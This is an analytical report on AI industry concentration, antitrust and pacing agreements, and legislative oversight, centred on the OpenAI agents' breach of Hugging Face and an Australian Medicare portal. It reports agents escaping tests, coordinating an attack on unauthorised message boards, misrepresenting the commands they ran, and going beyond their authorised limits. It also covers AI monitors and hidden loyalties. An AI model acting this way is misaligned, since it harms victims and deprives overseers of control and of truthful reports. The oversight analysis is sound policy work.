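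Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that restricting powerful models in the name of safety gives AI companies an information advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. The public would get a limited service such as ChatGPT, while company staff could study the full model, modify it and use it to build the next one. People who wanted power would try to join those companies, steal their models or get onto the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful group in the world.

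Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many experts can look for dangers. He argues that developing a model cannot itself do harm, because a model is only a mathematical function until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face hack makes that distinction less useful, because it happened during an internal test, before a law covering only finished products would have applied.

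His point about information is stronger, but it depends on how lawmakers write the rules. A law that keeps the public away from a model and leaves all testing to its developer would make the government as ignorant as he fears. A law that gives government testers full access before release would make officials better informed than they are now. It would also give them early access to a powerful tool, which is dangerous if the state is the threat.

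### Agreements to slow down

The safety case for few firms also appears in proposals that rivals slow down together. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development. In September Amodei called for a slower pace and asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss some safety questions.

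A company may be willing to delay only if its rivals do too. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $2 billion in lost sales if it delays alone, but $300 million if everyone delays. A developer that valued the extra safety work at $1 billion would agree to a joint delay but would not delay alone. Three companies can negotiate such a deal and check whether anyone is cheating more easily than thirty can.

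Competitors who agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, look very much like a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. An appeal to safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

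Antitrust lawyers disagree about how far this problem extends. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had agreed on common safety procedures instead, any delay in releases would have been only a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end and is therefore lawful. The law professor Roger Alford warns that companies could face charges of fixing quality if they agreed not to adopt certain safety measures. In a similar case, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

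Current and former enforcers mostly think honest safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited developers to bring him specific concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 government statement already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. The statement doesn't clearly cover agreements about when to release a model or how capable to make it, which are the ones that would slow development. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and aicentral reports that it has not replaced them. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

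The proposal has revived the charge that AI companies want the government to protect a cartel. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they wanted barriers against challengers. His view was personal, but it fits poorly with the theory that regulators like a small industry because it is convenient. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology advisory council, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

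These critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies that would get the waiver, and Sacks made his career as a technology investor. But lawmakers have raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The scope of the waiver also matters. Amodei asked for a narrow one, but Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad one.

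One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is by its effect on the companies that are behind. If three leaders pause for four months while everyone else keeps working, they could lose most of their lead to open-weight developers. An agreement that also stops followers from catching up, for example by requiring a licence that only the leaders can get, protects the leaders' position. But a pause by the leaders alone may do the least for safety, because a careless follower could overtake them. Any serious attempt to slow AI would have to restrain followers at some point, which would make it look more like the arrangement Ferguson fears.

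Axios reports that Altman wants the government, not any one company, to control the tools for slowing AI and to decide when to use them, so that the process is democratic. This would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since American law lets competitors lobby jointly for a rule and obey it once it passes. It would also give the government power over the pace of the whole industry. Officials would have to judge when a model was safe enough for work to continue, using evidence mostly from the companies awaiting their decision.

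## How concentration changes what a legislature can oversee

If officials judge when an AI model is safe enough, somebody has to check the officials as well as the companies. In a democracy, that job falls largely to the legislature. Legislators have to learn that something has gone wrong, understand it, get answers from the people responsible, and bring about a consequence such as a fine, a budget cut or a new law. If they fail at any step, oversight can fail. A committee that hears of a breach but can't follow the technical records will ask poor questions, and even full answers achieve little if nobody acts on them.

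### What few firms make easier and harder

A committee, like a regulator, can watch a few frontier developers more closely than hundreds. But a concentrated industry also has fewer people in a position to report a problem. An engineer who accuses an employer has few other places to do the same work, and rivals may keep quiet because they have had incidents of their own. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what to tell officials about them, though this gap in the law would exist in a crowded industry too.

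Committee staff can learn how a small industry works fairly quickly, because they have only a few companies' testing methods to master. Finding independent help is harder. Most people who could explain a frontier model to them work for the company that built it, and many academics rely on the same companies for access to models.

Concentration helps oversight most when legislators want to question someone. In late July 2026, days after news broke that an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to meet the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026). No senator could meet the heads of 500 companies in a week. But executives don't testify under oath at a private meeting, and getting sworn testimony from them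 can take much longer.

A state finds it harder to punish a company it depends on. In March 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy. Three months earlier HSBC had paid $1.9 billion over money laundering and avoided a criminal conviction. Holder later denied that any bank was too big to prosecute, but the problem he had described was real. A government that depended on one AI company would hesitate in the same way, whereas the Department of War could exclude Anthropic partly because it had alternatives.

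### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways legislators can find problems. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding routine hearings. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and to object, and it steps in when they complain.

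McCubbins and Schwartz thought members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take up members' time with conduct that bothers nobody and still miss most violations. An inspector who opens one test run in 20 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the single run that went wrong, but an employee who saw it happen can identify it. Other people also supply much of the time and money an alarm requires, and the legislator who responds gets the credit. A Congress that rarely inspects anything may therefore be doing more oversight than it seems.

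Alarms work only if somebody notices the problem and dares to report it. People near a polluting factory can smell the smoke, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can see what its agents do during internal tests, so the alarm depends on employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

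OpenAI later fired three safety researchers. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that had helped investigate the breach. According to OpenAI, the reason was that they had mishandled sensitive information, and their safety warnings played no part. All three deny having passed anything confidential to outsiders. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before talking to an outside safety group.

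AI could make this kind of alarm rarer because fewer people would know about a problem. It could help a plot stay secret for the same reason. If 100 employees know about a hidden problem and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it outside the company, the chance that at least one will is about 87 per cent. With ten employees, it is about 18 per cent.

Software might also detect things that people miss. OpenAI said in October that when it ran its new monitors on the records of the Hugging Face breach, they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, although the company already knew what it was looking for. An automatic monitor alerts only the people its owner chooses, and they probably won't include anyone in Congress unless a law requires it.

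### How much expertise Congress has

If alarms become less reliable, a legislature has to patrol more, which requires staff who understand what they are inspecting. Congress lost many such staff in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut House committee staff to about 1,250, from more than 2,000 in the early 1990s. The number has never returned to its earlier level. That year Congress also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff and had written some 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

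The office cost about $22 million in its last year. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day on having its own AI models search its records for further incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of the office's final budget in about six weeks, or about three months if that budget is adjusted for inflation.

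Congress has since rebuilt some capacity. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that grew to more than 100 people within a few years. But the team covers everything from medicine to energy, and committees still get much of their technical knowledge from witnesses. When the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, two of the four witnesses came from the industry's frontier developers or their association. One was an executive at Google, and the other was the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier developers. The remaining two were the head of a security start-up and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Committees should hear from developers, but they also need someone who can tell when the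 developers are wrong.

Evidence for legislative oversight can come from a small group. Congress's best evidence about the Hugging Face breach came from three people who spent six days at OpenAI.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

Congress learned of the breach in July, when OpenAI disclosed it. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security failures. They sent OpenAI 23 questions and gave it until 24 August to answer. But the Democrats were in the minority, so they could only request answers. Stanciuc explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) that it was up to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to get AI chief executives to testify under oath.

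OpenAI replied a week late. Casar called the response insufficient because it left out the logs he had asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). But Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did provide some logs. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI and has no obvious reason to favour it. Anthropic didn't tell Casar how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

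The three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research. They reported on 26 August that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An aide who spent two minutes on each one, eight hours a day, would need more than a year of working days to read them all. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also misrepresented which commands they had run. METR called the falsification small-scale, but a committee that obtained every log could still be misled.

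METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its access was limited. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that METR looked mainly at one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised boards since May, and that it did not determine when OpenAI learned of them. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, complained that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity.

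Hawley opened his own investigation on 9 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. OpenAI responded that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. The senators wanted more accountability but did not agree on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

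Congress heard about the attack within weeks, from the company responsible. It heard about the message boards from METR, around three months after agents had begun to use them. A newspaper revealed the employees' warnings, which OpenAI's reply to Casar had not mentioned. Congress had imposed no penalty by the end of October, when Casar and his colleagues sent OpenAI another 11 sets of questions.

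### Australia and the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates below come mostly from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

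| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | 109 |
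| 23 November | A minister releases the emails and messages | 157 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The government was also at fault for some of the delay, because it took about another week to tell the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He made the breach public in late September, more than three months after it happened.

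At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that nobody had contacted a minister because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and oversight that depends on such reports fails when the company doesn't recognise that a breach is serious.

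Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in the United States, which weakens any smaller country's power over companies based elsewhere. But the government was considering new rules and OpenAI wanted to repair relations with it, so the company had good reason to send a senior representative.

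Australia's parliamentary system helped in one respect. The governing party has no majority in the Senate, so ministers can't easily ignore requests for documents from senators outside the party. The minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence after one such request, from Senator Fatima Payman. In the US House of Representatives, Casar's party had nearly half the seats but could not force OpenAI to hand over any logs.

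The consequences in Australia have been mild but quick. The government has set up a taskforce, plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI now monitors its training tests as they run, and when it found another hack, it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Embarrassment can evidently change a company's behaviour without a fine, at least while the public is paying attention.

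### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

Because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was an obvious person for Congress to question about why restricted chips were reaching China. On 1 December 2026 he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified the next day, and Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

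Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had denied that chip smuggling was happening, but at the public hearing he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it". Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia's own lawyers had stopped sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in June 2025, 18 months before the hearing. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. They say that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang had a relationship, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, never gave her confidential information, and has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

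Legislators questioned two people from the same company separately, which let them compare the two accounts. Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job dealing with the Chinese government. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, said Huang had not mentioned this the day before, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Legislators can make this kind of comparison without knowing how to design a chip.

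Having one dominant manufacturer did not make the smuggling easier to trace. Huang said the chips were probably diverted by "our customer's customer's customer" and that it was difficult, if not impossible, to know where all of them end up, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. Legislators can watch one manufacturer, but its products pass through many small traders and data centres unknown to them.

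Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationships, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. Huang denies that Trump put pressure on the board, but WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Trump said the directors were easy to convince once Nvidia's share price began to fall. The shares lost more than $1.3 trillion in value in the month before the Senate hearing. With that much of the country's savings in one company, any president would be nervous about removing the person investors trust to run it.

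### Agreements that go round Congress

Some of the most important rules for AI companies have come from the White House. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls" and accepted the idea of internal and external safety auditors. But the accord is voluntary. The White House described it as "morally binding", a description that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, dismissed because a company could stop feeling bound.

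A concentrated industry makes such deals practical, since six signatories do most American work on frontier AI and the chips behind it. The accord took effect far sooner than a law could have, and it leaves room for regulation later. But Congress didn't debate its terms and has no special right to see what the auditors find. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump's earlier executive order on AI told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber attacks. There are good reasons to keep such results from hackers, but classification also prevents the few legislators who see them from discussing them with voters or most outside experts.

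Contracts and other deals can settle policy too. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Department of War fought over were terms in a contract, and Congress never voted on them. Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) notes that in August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and a competitor, AMD, could sell certain chips in China if the government got 15 per cent of the revenue. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and forbids taxes on exports, so a legislator could object to the deal on both grounds. Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that the White House had asked for the money. When donations can pay for a building, the president doesn't need to ask Congress for the funds.

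A national law or order can also displace state laws on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Such an order can't repeal a state's law, but it can attach conditions to federal funding and direct government lawyers to challenge the law in court, which may be enough to discourage some states.

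The states have been among the most active overseers of AI companies. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states seeking information about the Hugging Face hack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside supervision, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. These officials don't need permission from the Speaker or the president to act. Federal preemption might leave them their general powers over fraud and consumer protection, but they would no longer be able to enforce AI laws their legislatures had passed.

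Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case, because fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small developers, and a national regulator could afford better experts than Iowa can. But if five overseers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one notices is about 67 per cent. A single national overseer would have to be more than three times as likely to notice it as each of them to match that. The state inquiries did not provide five independent chances of discovering the breach, since they all began after OpenAI disclosed it. Having several inquiries helped later, because several offices could demand answers and no single politician could call them all off.

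### Whether the number of firms is to blame

Perhaps Congress would oversee AI badly however many companies there were. It has repeatedly failed to pass a bill on children's online safety that both parties support. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). But social media is also a concentrated industry with a lot of money for lobbying, so concentration could also explain why the children's bill failed. Dietary supplements show more clearly that an industry of many firms can escape close supervision. There are a great many manufacturers, and American law doesn't require them to give the regulator a list of their products.

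Party politics matters as well. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz found in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008) that Congress investigates the executive more often and more intensively when the president's opponents control it. On 3 December 2025, a year before the public hearing, Huang met privately with the Republicans on the same Senate committee. The meeting excluded Democrats, who asked for public testimony. Nvidia dominated its market on both dates, but in between, the press reported on the smuggling and on Huang's relationships, and the president's party lost an election.

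Republicans still controlled the Senate at the time of the hearing, and they were as harsh as the Democrats. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, said he didn't believe a word of Huang's testimony. So polarisation doesn't always prevent oversight, at least when an issue involves China and the president looks weaker than before.

Executive secrecy can obstruct a legislature however many firms an industry has. Huang testified that the White House had given him guidance before he spoke to Congress, including a reminder to be "thoughtful". He also said that he had regularly deleted messages, including some exchanged with Trump.

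Polarisation can't explain why Australia heard about the Medicare breach so late, since a committee with members from both main parties wanted the facts and the government was embarrassed not to have had them. Concentration is also hard to blame, because OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach at once, and a start-up with many competitors could have sent the same email just as late.

Concentration probably has more effect on who can give legislators an independent view, and on whether a government dares to punish anyone. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents and had good reason to complain. In September Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia has its own reasons to want AI developers to behave, but it also sells them chips, and OpenAI is one of its most important customers. If the sale goes through, an independent witness will belong to a company that profits from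 the industry's growth. Trump's efforts for Huang also suggest that a government's dependence on one company can protect the person who runs it, though a president might do the same for a friend with a much smaller business.

### What the next Congress plans

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes proposals that they and some Republicans have been circulating. Several of these proposals would strengthen particular steps of oversight.

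| Proposal | Step it would help | How |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reporting | Learning of a problem | Companies could no longer choose whether to tell the government |
| Continuous independent evaluation of frontier models | Learning and understanding | Outside experts would inspect models without waiting for a complaint |
| Transparency rules for high-risk models | Understanding | Legislators could compare companies' claims with published information |
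| Federal safety standards | Imposing a consequence | A regulator or court could penalise a specific failure |
| A compulsory "kill switch" | Imposing a consequence | A company would have to be able to stop its systems after a breach |

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants to go much further and permanently ban superintelligence. Incident reporting looks like the easiest proposal to pass, because OpenAI has asked Congress for compulsory national rules that include it, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. But "incident" could mean anything from a successful hack to an agent's failed attempt to get into a restricted system, and companies and legislators may well disagree about which events count. Any new law would also need 60 votes in the Senate and, if Trump vetoed it, two thirds of both chambers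 to override him.

Legislators haven't agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones, or whether the Senate should have a new committee for AI. Oversight is now spread across committees, which is how a subcommittee on disaster management came to investigate OpenAI. A single committee could hire specialists and keep them for years. It would also give the industry one group of senators to lobby, and if its chair lost interest, nobody else would be clearly responsible for continuing the work.

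Radsch wants the new majority to plan for sustained scrutiny so that it avoids "another cycle of CEO appearances with no follow-through". The first test will be Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces chip export rules. The Banking Committee has asked him to testify on 17 December and voted without objection to subpoena him if he doesn't come. Meeks plans public hearings on Nvidia in the House once Democrats take over.

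Committees can issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or the president's consent, so the new majority will be able to demand sworn answers from AI executives even if every AI bill fails. The industry will be about as concentrated in January as it was in August, when OpenAI missed Casar's deadline. If OpenAI then starts answering promptly and completely, party control was probably a bigger obstacle to oversight than industry concentration.

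## Measures to keep power dispersed, and what each costs

Even if Congress oversaw AI companies well, the same few companies would still control the technology. Other proposals would change who controls it, who gets the income from it, whose orders government AI follows, or how people find out about abuses. Almost all have drawbacks, and several would weaken one possible ruler by strengthening another.

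### Rules for the AI market

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Narechania and Sitaraman propose rules modelled on those for American railways and telephone companies. They consider antitrust lawsuits useful but slow, because courts deal with one company at a time and usually after the harm has happened. Rules that apply from the start could prevent companies that control chips or cloud computing from using that control against the businesses that depend on them.

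Structural separation keeps a company out of certain businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a financial interest, so a railway that owned a coal mine could not favour its own coal. A similar law could bar Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate cloud computing, from developing AI models.

A milder rule, non-discrimination, would let them do both if they offered rival developers the same prices and access as their own. But equal prices can be unfair. Suppose an hour of computing costs a cloud company $2 to provide, and it charges everyone $3, including its own AI lab. The lab's extra dollar goes back to its parent company, so the hour costs the group only $2, while rivals pay $3. A regulator would have to control the price as well, and watch for subtler favours such as early access to new chips. Narechania and Sitaraman add that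 rivals may be afraid to complain about a company whose computers they need. Separation is easier to enforce, because the regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

Separation could also weaken competition. If Google had to sell its Gemini models, the buyer might lack the money to keep them at the frontier. Narechania and Sitaraman would leave chips and cloud computing together for now, since combining them may have technical benefits.

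Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers. American telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they move to a competitor. If AI developers had to offer a common interface, a hospital could replace one company's model with another's without rewriting its software. This would cost little and pose almost no danger. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data. That would reduce the leader's data advantage, but the shared model's mistakes would affect everyone who used it.

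Governments could also provide computing themselves, as Japan planned to do with a public supercomputer for AI companies. Sitaraman argues in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that this would make the public sector less dependent on contracts with a few suppliers. That holds only if the government owns the computers. The planned National AI Research Resource in the United States could buy some of its computing from commercial providers, which would send public money to the companies it was supposed to compete with. A public cloud would also let officials decide who gets scarce chips, though universities and non-profits could instead own it jointly as a cooperative.

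Users of open-weight models do not depend on the developer, but they still depend on the owners of chips and data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that openness has often left large companies dominant. Amazon built its own database service on the open-source product MongoDB, and phones still have only two major operating systems even though Google's Android is open source.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, publishers and researchers bargain together over the material AI companies train on. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the gain goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Organisations representing large groups of producers would negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting requirements. A thousand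 newspapers negotiating together might have considerable leverage, even though one alone has little because a model can learn the same facts elsewhere. Producers bargaining this way would need protection from antitrust law.

Australia tried something similar for news with a 2021 law that pushed Google and Facebook to pay publishers, and the two companies signed more than 30 deals. But in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals, and it had already blocked news in Canada to avoid paying under a comparable law. AI companies might also refuse to pay, especially if training depends less on collected text than it used to. Licence fees would be hardest on newcomers, since the largest developers have already trained on material they took without paying.

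### Taxes and public ownership

A tax on AI companies would redistribute some of the wealth from AI without changing who controls the companies. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed taxing large companies' excess profits, digital advertising and AI usage to help workers who need new jobs, according to The Business Times. A usage tax would raise money even if competition kept profits low, but customers would pay part of it.

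Public ownership could transfer control as well as money. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to turn AI companies into "public trust corporations". He says the public should elect or appoint at least half of their members (CBS News, *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*), whom Roth (2026) describes as board members in *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*. His campaign's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026) presents the plan as going one step further than a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026.

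Sanders's summary of that bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, explains how it would work:

1. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over half of its shares as a one-time tax.
2. A fund in the Treasury would hold the shares. Sanders estimates that they would be worth about $7 trillion.
3. Seven commissioners would use the shares to vote on company decisions. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.
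4. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. On Sanders's estimate that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American.

Companies with other businesses would also have to separate their AI operations from the rest within 90 days. That is much faster than AT&T's break-up, which took almost two years after the company agreed to it.

The annual payments could gradually undo the public's control. Companies that are losing money rarely pay dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5 per cent of its holdings every year, a 50 per cent stake would shrink to about 30 per cent in ten years, whatever happened to the share price. Even a 50 per cent stake might give the public less control than it seems to. OpenAI's non-profit foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors with a much smaller stake, and Sanders's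 summary doesn't mention such arrangements.

A bigger danger is that a president could fill the commission with allies and gain power over every large AI company at once. The party limit and Senate confirmation offer some protection, but legal independence can be fragile. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for certain kinds of misconduct or neglect.

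The government would also regulate companies whose share prices helped pay for its programmes. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974. Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. But the payments would fall too, and voters who relied on them might resist any regulation that lowered share prices.

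TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing and notes that Norway's fund limits itself to 10 per cent of any listed company. Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller stake. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, cites a Financial Times report that each leading AI company would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public fund. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Paying out 5 per cent of that amount each year would give each American about $6 a year.

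Control over a company can be separated from a share of its income. In the takeover of U.S. Steel, the government got a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures but doesn't entitle it to part of the profits, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Alaska's fund pays residents from oil wealth, $1,000 each in 2025, without giving them control of the oil companies. But Alaska's governor cut the payment by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment depended on the annual budget. People who rely on such a payment still need enough political power to defend it.

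### Whose orders government AI should follow

Forethought, whose report on coups warned of AI loyal to one leader, recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. It also recommends that systems that do AI research refuse to put hidden loyalties into later models. Many armies already have a similar rule, requiring soldiers to disobey obviously illegal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

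An AI system that refused orders too readily would be almost useless. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and the system refuses 99 per cent of illegal orders and 1 per cent of legal ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 9,999. It would be better to send doubtful orders to a second person, as long as whoever gave the order couldn't choose or dismiss that person. This would take time, which an army in combat may not have.

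AI that followed the law would protect democracy best when the threat was an open coup. But if a leader persuaded a compliant legislature to change the law, the same systems would enforce the new law. Governments may also resist buying them. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" would in principle allow a model that refuses illegal orders, but the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic treated built-in refusals themselves as a possible danger.

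Forethought also advises armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty could not spread through the whole military. Suppose each supplier's system has an independent 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to someone. With three suppliers, the chance that all three are disloyal is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Because a coup may need only a few battalions, using several suppliers helps only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal one. The systems will also fail together if they all use the same compromised component.

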